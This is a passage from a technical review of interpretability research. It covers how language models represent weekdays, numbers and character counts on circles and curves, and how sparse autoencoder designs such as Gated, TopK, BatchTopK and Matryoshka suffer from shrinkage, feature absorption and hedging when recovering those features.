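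This shows that the circle encodes the day, but not how the model adds two days to it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. This differs from rotation around the circle, which would be an obvious method, since small networks trained on modular arithmetic do compute with periodic representations.

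Their evidence comes from copying part of an activation between prompts. They found the subspace that held the answer and copied its contents from "6+8=" into a question about months, which made the model answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Copying from month questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September and would have the same position on a twelve-month circle. Even when the model got a month question wrong, the copied contents often produced the right sum.

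Both results can be true if the circle represents the month in the question and a different representation encodes the sum. Feucht and colleagues could read a circle from the month token throughout the network. At the last token, where the model does the addition in layer 18, they could not read one reliably until layers 22 to 25. They tested only one model, on questions that involve addition.

### Are there values between Monday and Tuesday?

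The days may also not form a continuous circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts.

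The shifts also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway to its neighbour changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the day plane, which separated late times from early ones, changed it by between one and two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for intermediate values in prompts where the day could be either of two. The activations mostly moved inwards along the line from one of the days to the centre, instead of around the circle towards the other day. When they steered the activation around the circle in layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Steering in layer 28 gave a smoother response, which probably explains why earlier work that steered late layers found smooth changes. They conclude that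 the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

The evidence for this is good but has gaps. Part of the step pattern in the output comes from the scores of the weekday names themselves, and low sensitivity may not always mark the activations a model normally produces. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, so the result may not extend to continuous ones such as colour or temperature.

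If it is right, weekdays are a weaker counterexample than they first appeared. An autoencoder could represent all seven days exactly by giving each its own latent, with one latent active at a time. But the seven directions would still lie in one plane. If they were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days would have a cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas superposition assumes that directions are nearly perpendicular.

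### Numbers, character counts and vector lengths

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent the numbers in two-digit additions on a helix. One coordinate increases with the number n, and two others, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), give a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. When T is 10, the numbers 14 and 24 share the same position on the circle, so that position gives the last digit.

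Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B represents sums on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, including when it adds months, days and hours. Short periods help to separate neighbouring numbers. On the circle with period 100, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart, while on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. To test whether these coordinates affect the model's answers, the researchers fitted probes for them on ordinary sums and used the probes to set a new sum in the other tasks. The answers changed accordingly, but the intervention needed a scaling factor of 10, so these coordinates may not determine the answer alone.

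The best-understood curve represents the number of characters so far in a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking this count. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay on a twisting curve, with six dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance. A linear probe can still predict the count along a single direction with an R² of 0.985.

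Two interventions suggest that the model uses this six-dimensional subspace. Removing the subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing its contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for a model to use a curve here. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would need either very long vectors or very small gaps. A curve also allows rotation, which the model uses to compare the current count with the line width. One attention head (a component that brings in information from earlier tokens) rotates the two curves so that a count aligns with a slightly larger width. Their dot product is then large when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were represented by a single number, the product would grow as either increased.

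Other continuous concepts also seem to form curves or surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves for age and temperature in Llama-3.1-8B, and a bowl-shaped surface for colours, with hue varying around the bowl. Researchers in this area call such smooth curves and surfaces manifolds. Moving activations from one value to the next changed the model's answers smoothly. This is some evidence that the model uses these shapes, although the weekday results show that smoothness can depend on the layer.

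A different kind of counterexample comes from gated recurrent units, networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep updating a single vector. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Róbert Csordás and colleagues that such networks represent a token's position by how much they scale the token's vector, so position has no direction of its own. In a simplified version, the network stores the sequence AB as a + b/2 and BA as a/2 + b, where a and b are the vectors for the two tokens. The network learned this on a simple copying task, so it is only weak evidence about large language models.

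### What an autoencoder does with a circle

The effect of dividing a circle among latents can be calculated. Suppose a feature takes every position on a unit circle equally often, and the dictionary has N evenly spaced directions in the same plane. If only one latent can be active, the best choice is the nearest direction. At an angle φ from it, the best strength is cos φ and the squared error is sin²φ. The angle varies evenly between −π/N and π/N, so the average error is:

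1/2 − (N/4π) sin(2π/N)

The circle has a variance of 1, so this error is also the share of variance the autoencoder misses. For large N it is close to π²/(3N²), so doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter. An autoencoder can therefore keep assigning more latents to a curved feature as the dictionary grows, which also affects scaling curves.

With two active latents, four directions at right angles are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. Their strengths are the positive and negative parts of the two coordinates, which a standard ReLU encoder with no bias can compute. But the L1 penalty is still lower with more directions. If the two nearest of N evenly spaced directions reconstruct the point exactly, their strengths add up to (N/π) tan(π/N) on average, which falls as N grows.

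| Directions N | Error with one active latent | Average sum of strengths for an exact reconstruction with two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.01 |

The penalty is λ times the last column, so going from four directions to eight lowers the loss even though the reconstruction was already perfect. Engels and colleagues expected this, arguing that the sparsity penalty leads the autoencoder to learn many directions instead of a few.

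The latents may be hard to interpret even when the reconstruction is exact. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, and the autoencoder has four latent directions. The latent at 0 degrees has strength 1.00 for Monday and 0.62 for both Sunday and Tuesday. The latent at 90 degrees has strength 0.78 for Tuesday, 0.97 for Wednesday and 0.43 for Thursday. No single latent represents Tuesday, and identifying it requires both of the latents that fire for it. Explained variance would not reveal this problem, because it would still be 100 per cent.

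### Curves in trained autoencoders

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division in a real dictionary, a crosscoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder) with 10 million latents. Ten latents responded smoothly to different ranges of the character count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65, with about two active at a time. Together, they reconstructed the averages for all 150 counts well, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The researchers say such latents are useful for finding a mechanism but break it into many small pieces, which makes it harder to understand.

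Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the curve's subspace and represents every point on it. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches of the curve and rarely fire together. In dilution, many overlapping latents fire and no small group of them is enough to represent the curve.

An idealised sparse code provably captures a curve that spans k dimensions if k of the dictionary's directions span the same subspace, the reconstruction is good, and no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine of 1/(2k − 1) or more. The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. A dictionary with eight evenly spaced directions around a circle exceeds the limit, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.71. It may still capture the circle, since the condition is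 sufficient but not necessary. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also cannot give a direction a negative strength, so they need at least three directions to represent a circle centred on zero, although the circle spans only two dimensions.

In artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, the autoencoder captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, it shattered the shapes, and with more it diluted them. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five designs of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and kept those with an explained variance above 0.85. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving even when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the concept occupied, and they classify this as dilution. When the concept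 was the calendar year, most of the autoencoders had some latents that fired on every tenth year and others that indicated the decade.

### Whether subspaces still add

Circles and curves contradict the claim that features are one-dimensional, but they may still add to one another. Engels and colleagues propose replacing the sum of directions with a sum of subspaces:

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Here each fᵢ is a short vector, such as a point on a circle, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace, nearly perpendicular to the others. If every fᵢ is a single number, the formula reduces to the original superposition hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues make the same modelling assumption for curves and surfaces.

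Gupta and colleagues found some direct evidence for this kind of addition in 49,678 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. Activations for the same day varied between excerpts, with a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius. They then ended each excerpt with each of the seven days in turn and subtracted the average of the seven activations, which removes anything the context adds equally to every day. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius, so the shared shift accounts for nearly 90 per cent of the squared scatter. Contexts also changed the size of the circle, which simple addition does not allow, but they did not rotate it much.

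Addition would also make it easy to decide whether the next word fits, the final step of the line-break task. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If the two representations add, a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real activations and got an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

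This weaker hypothesis would fail if one concept's location in its subspace depended on another concept. This would happen if context rotated the circle of days, and the noun–verb interaction measured by Houghton and colleagues is a mild real example. The recurrent networks are a more serious case. If position only multiplies a token's vector, and the token vectors average to zero, then the average activation is the same for every position. Position therefore has no subspace of its own and affects the activation only through its interaction with the token.

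Counting every pair of token and position as a separate feature would make the representation a sum of features again, as it did for words and classes. Here researchers have to fix the number of dimensions of each subspace in advance, as well as the list of concepts, because a large enough subspace could hold any pattern.

### The geometry an encoder assumes

An encoder's formula limits the region of activation space where a latent can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out this region for three common designs: the standard ReLU encoder; JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero; and TopK, which keeps only the k largest values.

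| Encoder | Where a latent fires | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle and have equal numbers of dimensions |

Suppose a model arranges the days of the week around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) at full strength and (0.5, 0) at half strength. Tuesday and Sunday at full strength are at (0.62, 0.78) and (0.62, −0.78). Their midpoint, (0.62, 0), lies between the two Mondays, so no straight line can separate both Mondays from both neighbours. A ReLU latent whose input comes only from this plane must therefore fail to fire for the half-strength Monday or also fire for a neighbouring day. A TopK encoder with k = 1 can identify Monday in this case, because Monday's latent has the largest value at either strength. The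 problem also disappears if the model stores the strength along a third direction, as in the GPT-2 circles of Engels and colleagues, because the encoder can then adjust its threshold.

TopK autoencoders use the same number of active latents, k, for every activation, even though a six-dimensional concept needs more latents than a one-dimensional one. This is a weakness, but in practice k covers all the concepts present at once, so some of these differences may average out.

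Neither a TopK encoder nor a ReLU encoder can give each position in the recurrent network its own latent. Doubling an activation doubles all its dot products, so a TopK encoder without biases selects the same latents. A ReLU latent can respond only to vectors longer than some threshold, so it cannot respond to the middle of three lengths without also responding to the longest.

Two encoders can activate each latent on the same part of a circle but reconstruct the circle differently. For only one of N latents to be active at a time, both encoders need a threshold of cos(π/N). With this threshold, JumpReLU gives the one-latent errors calculated above. A standard ReLU outputs only the excess over the threshold, which falls to zero midway between neighbouring latent directions. Even with the best rescaling, its error is about 27 per cent with four latents and 19 per cent with eight, and it never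 falls below about 17 per cent however many latents are used.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE to handle concepts with curved boundaries and concepts with different numbers of dimensions. They report that it found concepts the other designs missed, and argue that no single design will suit every concept.

### Matching pursuit and groups of latents

Another option is to choose latents one at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an autoencoder around matching pursuit, an older sparse coding algorithm. The encoder picks the direction that has the largest dot product with the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution and repeats the process on the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just chosen.

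Matching pursuit reduces the error in the earlier example of three directions in a plane. For the activation a₁ + a₂, the standard encoder gave both latents a strength of 1/2 and left a squared error of 25 per cent. Matching pursuit first picks a₁ with strength 1/2, then a₂ with 3/4, then a₁ again with 3/8 and a₂ again with 3/16. The error falls to 19 per cent after two steps and about 1 per cent after four, as each latent's total strength approaches the correct value of 1.

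Costa and colleagues designed the matching pursuit method for hierarchies, in which a general concept such as "animal" may be perpendicular to "dog" while "dog" and "cat" overlap. On artificial hierarchies of this kind, they report that only matching pursuit preserved both the overlap within levels and the separation between them. They also report richer features in the image model DINOv2 and in CLIP, which handles images and text. Each extra step lowers the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged, so users can choose the number of active latents after training, whereas TopK autoencoders often get worse when users change k.

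The method requires extra computation because each step compares the remaining activation with the whole dictionary. Bricken and colleagues' objection to strong algorithms also applies, since this encoder may extract information that the model itself cannot use. The method also does not reunite a concept that is split across latents. With eight directions around a circle, two steps reconstruct every point exactly, but the circle is still spread over eight latents.

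Grouping latents after training tackles that problem directly. Engels and colleagues grouped them by the similarity of their directions, but this would miss the exact four-direction solution for a circle, whose directions are all perpendicular or opposite. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by when they fire instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and fitted the Ising model, which comes from physics:

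probability of a pattern ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often a latent fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents. A strongly positive link means they fire together, as in capture, while a strongly negative one means they fire at different times, as in shattering. Either can show that two latents belong to the same curve.

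On Llama-3.1-8B, this method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one the researchers had not known about, for degrees of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. A comparison of five ways to measure the link between latents used only nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler count of how often latents fire together separated these concepts best, while similarity of direction failed. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

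## How training chooses latents, and the errors it builds in

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder does not measure whether its latents match features. If a dictionary of mixed or incomplete latents has a lower loss than the true features would, training tends to produce that dictionary. We can derive several of these errors from the loss, and researchers have repeatedly redesigned the sparsity rule to remove them.

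### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes strengths too low. Suppose an activation is exactly a times a latent's direction, so that the right strength is a. If the latent has strength z instead, the loss is:

(a − z)² + λz

This is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 2 becomes 1.8, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and a strength of 0.1 becomes zero. Researchers call this shrinkage. Multiplying all the strengths by a constant afterwards cannot undo it, because weak features lose a larger share than strong ones.

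Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, removed most of the effect by separating the encoder's two tasks, detecting which latents are active and estimating how strong each one is. Their Gated autoencoder computes a gate and a magnitude for each latent. The latent's strength is the magnitude if the gate is positive and zero otherwise. The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, because only detection needs a sparsity penalty.

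A gate is either open or closed, so a tiny change in its value usually has no effect on the reconstruction, and the reconstruction error provides no gradient for adjusting it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore added a third term to the loss, which penalizes the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from the positive gate values. This term increases the computation per training step by about half.

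They tested the design on three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and gave the ordinary autoencoders 50 per cent more latents because they take less compute to train. The Gated autoencoders still needed only about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. Their reconstructions also had the right length on average, whereas those of ordinary autoencoders were too short, especially at high values of λ. The effect on interpretability was small at most. In a blind comparison, the researchers and their colleagues scored latents from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable), and the Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

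### Thresholds and fixed budgets

In a Gated autoencoder, the gate and the magnitude use the same encoder direction, up to scale, so the encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder with a threshold for each latent. JumpReLU autoencoders learn these thresholds directly. TopK autoencoders need no penalty on activation strength, so they avoid shrinkage, and the user sets L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ.

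TopK keeps k latents for each token, while BatchTopK keeps an average of k per token across a batch. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens. Three latents have values of 5, 1 and 0.2 on the first token and 4, 3.5 and 3 on the second. TopK keeps 5 and 1 for the first token, and 4 and 3.5 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch, so the first token gets one latent and the second gets three. After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

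| Design | How it keeps the code sparse | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Penalises the sum of strengths | None of those below |
| Gated | Penalises a separate gate for each latent | Shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | Shrinkage |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest values per token | Shrinkage, and the indirect control of L0 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps k values per token on average | TopK's fixed number per token |
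| Matryoshka | Adds nested losses to one of the rules above | Absorption |

According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B better than TopK does. Its results against JumpReLU are mixed when measured by how much the language model's predictions worsen after reconstructions replace the original activations.

### Why a general latent has holes

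In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it seems to describe. Better thresholds do not help with this. Suppose a model has a parent feature p, such as "starts with S", and a child feature c, such as "is the word *short*", which never occurs without the parent. Their directions are perpendicular and have length one. When both features are present at strength 1, the activation is p + c, and an autoencoder can represent it exactly in two ways.

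| Code for p + c | Strengths | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent along p and one along c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent along p + c | √2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The second code scores lower on both measures. It requires the parent latent to fire for p alone but not for p + c. An ordinary encoder can do this with the direction p − c, whose dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c. The child's latent can use √2c, whose dot product is 0 with p and √2 with p + c. Reconstruction stays perfect, and the average penalty falls by about 0.59λ times the frequency of the child, so for any positive λ the loss is lower with a hole in the parent latent. A TopK autoencoder has no L1 penalty, but the second code frees one of its k active latents for another feature.

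Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that partial absorption already helps. Let the child's latent carry a share δ of the parent, so that it points along c + δp, and let the parent latent supply the remaining 1 − δ. If the decoder directions have length one, the strengths on p + c add up to:

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1, so gradient descent has a downhill path all the way. (Their own proof lets the child's direction grow longer, in which case the total falls from 2 to 1.)

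They also trained autoencoders with four latents on artificial data made from four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair, and the other two latents remained correct.

When feature strengths vary, the parent latent can fire weakly where it would otherwise be silent. A single latent along p + c fixes the ratio between the two features, so it cannot represent a strong parent with a weak child. In a second experiment, the parent's strength varied around 1 while the child's stayed at 1. With the child present, the parent latent fired weakly as a correction, at 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1 and 0.12 when it was 0.9, and was silent at 0.75. Without the child, it fired at 1 for a parent of strength 1. A weaker form of absorption also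 appeared when the child occurred alone 5 per cent of the time, so the hierarchy need not be strict.

### The first-letter experiments

Spelling is a convenient test for absorption in real models because anyone can check whether a word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and took the activation at that word. For each letter, they fitted a linear probe and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction. The autoencoders had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each and came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind.

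None of the latents matched the probes. One typical latent, in layer 3, seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are on S words) with recall (the share of S words on which it fires), is 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Instead, a different latent fires, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens.

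The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. When the researchers removed it, the model's score for S fell sharply relative to the other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. When they took the S direction out of this latent before removing it, the effect nearly vanished. So for this word, the information about the first letter was in the "short" latent, as the derivation predicts.

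To measure how often this happens, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a case as absorption if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. It was above zero in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. They also found absorption in the L1 and TopK autoencoders they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

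The measure probably underestimates the absorption rate, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has copied the letter to a later token. However, first letters may be an unusually bad case, because every word falls entirely under one first letter and latents for single words are common in these dictionaries. A concept such as deception has less clear subtypes, so the rate for spelling may not apply to it.

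Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent as a detector. The S latent's strongest activating examples would all be correct, so a person reading them would have no hint that "short" was missing. In feature splitting, by contrast, a general latent splits into narrower ones that are each easy to recognise, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

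A smaller dictionary has fewer specialised latents to absorb the general ones, but more features have to share a latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when two correlated features share one latent, it learns a mixture of them.

Suppose a dictionary has a single latent with the same direction in the encoder and the decoder. The parent p occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs, and p and c occur together on 10 per cent. A latent along p reconstructs the parent perfectly and misses the child every time, which gives an average squared error of 0.1. If the latent tilts towards c by an angle θ, the error becomes:

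0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

The minimum is at about 17 degrees, where the error is 0.07. The mixture slightly increases the error in the common case but greatly reduces it in the rarer case, so the squared error falls overall. Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum in the cases Chanin and colleagues plotted. They also trained a single-latent autoencoder with slightly different frequencies. By the same calculation, the latent's component along c should be 0.24 times its component along p, and they measured about a quarter.

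Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy of features. When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent picked up a negative component of the missing feature. When they were positively correlated but could each occur alone, a high enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the autoencoder's fixed offset b still included the missing feature at a strength equal to that feature's frequency.

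| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity rule | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Relation needed between features | Hierarchy, or nearly so | Any correlation |
| Result | Parent latent fails to fire; child latent includes the parent's direction | One latent mixes both features in encoder and decoder |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

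To look for hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. They also trained the original for the same time without the new latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should change along the directions of the new latents. They measured this change and subtracted the change that 64 random directions would give. On Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was largest at 4,096 latents and below, and it had not reached zero at 65,536. L0 made much less difference than width. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages some of the positive mixing.

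Hedging and absorption make it hard to choose a dictionary's width. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, and even very wide dictionaries probably have fewer latents than a large model has features.

### Nested dictionaries

Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka autoencoder to deal with absorption. It orders its latents and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss is the sum over these nested groups:

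Σ over groups m of (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ)

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, which is zero for versions that use TopK or BatchTopK.

The earlier example shows why this works when the first group contains only the parent latent and the second contains both latents. On the input p + c, separate latents leave an error of 1 in the first group and none in the second, with penalties of λ and 2λ, so the total loss is 1 + 3λ. If the parent latent has a hole, the first group reconstructs nothing and leaves an error of 2. The second group is still exact, with a penalty of √2λ, so the total is 2 + 1.41λ. Separate latents therefore have the lower loss when λ is below about 0.63. The TopK versions have no penalty, so separate latents always have the lower loss in them.

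But the first group is itself a very narrow autoencoder, and narrowness produces hedging. With only one latent, it can reduce its error by tilting the parent latent towards the child. *Feature Hedging* therefore concludes that Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but increase hedging. The paper also found that changing the relative weight of the groups in the loss could improve the balance, though both faults remained.

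### The wrong number of active latents

In the first-letter experiments, *A is for Absorption* also found that autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 had the reverse. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and about 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied from letter to letter, so these ranges are not a general recommendation.

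Setting k too low or too high can change the directions a dictionary learns. Suppose k is 1, but two perpendicular features sometimes occur together. A dictionary with only the two true directions misses one of them on those inputs, so an extra latent along their sum lowers the error. Now suppose the features never occur together, but k is 2. The true directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct every input exactly, but so do (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, 1). For example, (1, 0) is about 1.04 times the first tilted direction plus 0.21 times the second. When k allows more active latents than an input needs, reconstruction error can therefore be the same for the true directions and the tilted ones.

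Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test that suggests how large the effect can be. Its artificial data had 128 features, and a feature counted as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the features (about 126) at k = 20 but 23.4 per cent (about 30) at k = 50.

The test came from the paper that introduced Group Bias Adaptation, a training method that divides the latents into groups and adjusts their biases so that each group fires at a chosen frequency. The method recovered all 128 true features when the chosen frequencies covered those of the features, but five (3.9 per cent) when they did not. It replaces an assumption about how many features are active with one about how often each is active, and nobody knows either number for a real model.

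### One pass or many

Some errors come from the encoder and would remain even if every direction in the dictionary were right. The standard encoder computes all the strengths in one pass with a single matrix. Full sparse coding instead searches for the best strengths for each activation separately. A common algorithm for this, called ISTA, starts with all strengths at zero and repeats the following step:

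z ← ReLU(z + η(Dᵀ(x − Dz) − λ/2))

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, x − Dz is the part of the activation still unexplained (ignoring the offset b), and η is the step size. With η = 1, the first step gives ReLU(Dᵀx − λ/2), which is an ordinary encoder with the decoder's directions as its weights and a bias of −λ/2. A standard autoencoder therefore in effect stops after one step, although training can adjust its encoder to compensate.

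The extra steps solve the earlier problem of three directions in a plane. When λ is negligible and the input is a₁ + a₂, the first step gives both latents a strength of 1/2, as the encoder did. The next two steps raise the strengths to 3/4 and then 7/8, which reduces the squared error from 25 per cent to about 6 and then 1.6 per cent. When the input is 2a₁, the first step is already exact, so later steps change nothing.

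In 2026 Wenjie Sun and colleagues studied this gap on Gemma-2-2B, using 200 steps of ISTA as a reference, and proposed LocA-SAE to reduce it. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that such methods can improve the codes, but point out that better inference does not show that the latents are the intended features. Matching pursuit also narrows the gap.

A better search would not remove absorption. If the dictionary contains a latent along p + c, the exact code for p + c with the lowest sparsity penalty uses that latent and leaves the parent inactive, and a perfect search would find that code. A more accurate encoder brings the code closer to the minimum of the loss, so it helps only where that minimum is the correct code.

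### Recovering known features

With artificial data, researchers can directly count how many features an autoencoder finds. The test by Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and 32 latents per dimension, the same ratio as in many real autoencoders. Previous tests typically used about two latents per dimension, which makes the features easier to recover.

When each direction was active on 0.625 per cent of inputs, only TopK recovered nearly all the directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka reached an explained variance of about 0.67, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions matched a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents per input leaves training less freedom to settle on other solutions. Because the features were independent and there were enough latents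 for all of them, neither absorption nor hedging, as derived above, explains why the other three designs failed.

In the long-tailed version of the data, frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. TopK again found the most directions, 43 per cent against 7 to 9 per cent for the others, although all four methods had the same explained variance. All four mostly missed the rare directions.

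This frequency bias follows from averaging the error over inputs. With the frequencies they used, the most common 8 per cent of directions account for about 55 per cent of all activity, and the rarer half for less than 1 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore leave out the rarer half with almost no effect on its explained variance. A latent that slightly improves the reconstruction of common features can lower the loss more than one that represents a rare feature perfectly. Changing the training data or the loss can give rare concepts more weight. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that this improves access to them, although someone must decide which data to emphasise.

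In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived an exact solution for a simplified autoencoder and found that it generally fails to fully recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. They propose reweighting the reconstruction error to emphasize the underlying features over the mixed activations, and report more interpretable latents. The analysis assumes that the encoder and decoder share weights, so it does not directly apply to most autoencoders in use.

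Independent features are unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial dataset with correlations, hierarchies and superposition. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it. The table shows explained variance and the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest learned direction, at L0 values of 20 and 100.

| Design | Explained variance (L0 20 / 100) | Similarity to true features (L0 20 / 100) |
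|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.64 / 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.44 / 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.80 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.31 / 0.38 |

Here explained variance ranks the designs in nearly the same order as recovery does, unlike on the long-tailed data. It is still a poor measure of how good the recovery is, since BatchTopK and JumpReLU explain 89 per cent of the variance with an average similarity of only about 0.5. All four designs also did better at the higher L0, whereas TopK did far worse with a higher k in the test with 128 features. Whether a given L0 is too low or too high therefore depends on the data.

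Matryoshka came last at both settings, even though this dataset contains the hierarchies it was designed for. On the long-tailed data, it found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. So its nested losses did not improve recovery overall, though they may still reduce absorption. Similarity between directions is a poor measure of absorption. A parent latent that fails to fire when the child is present can still have exactly the right decoder direction and score 1, while the child's latent, along p + c, has a similarity of 0.71 with c.

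### From artificial data to language models

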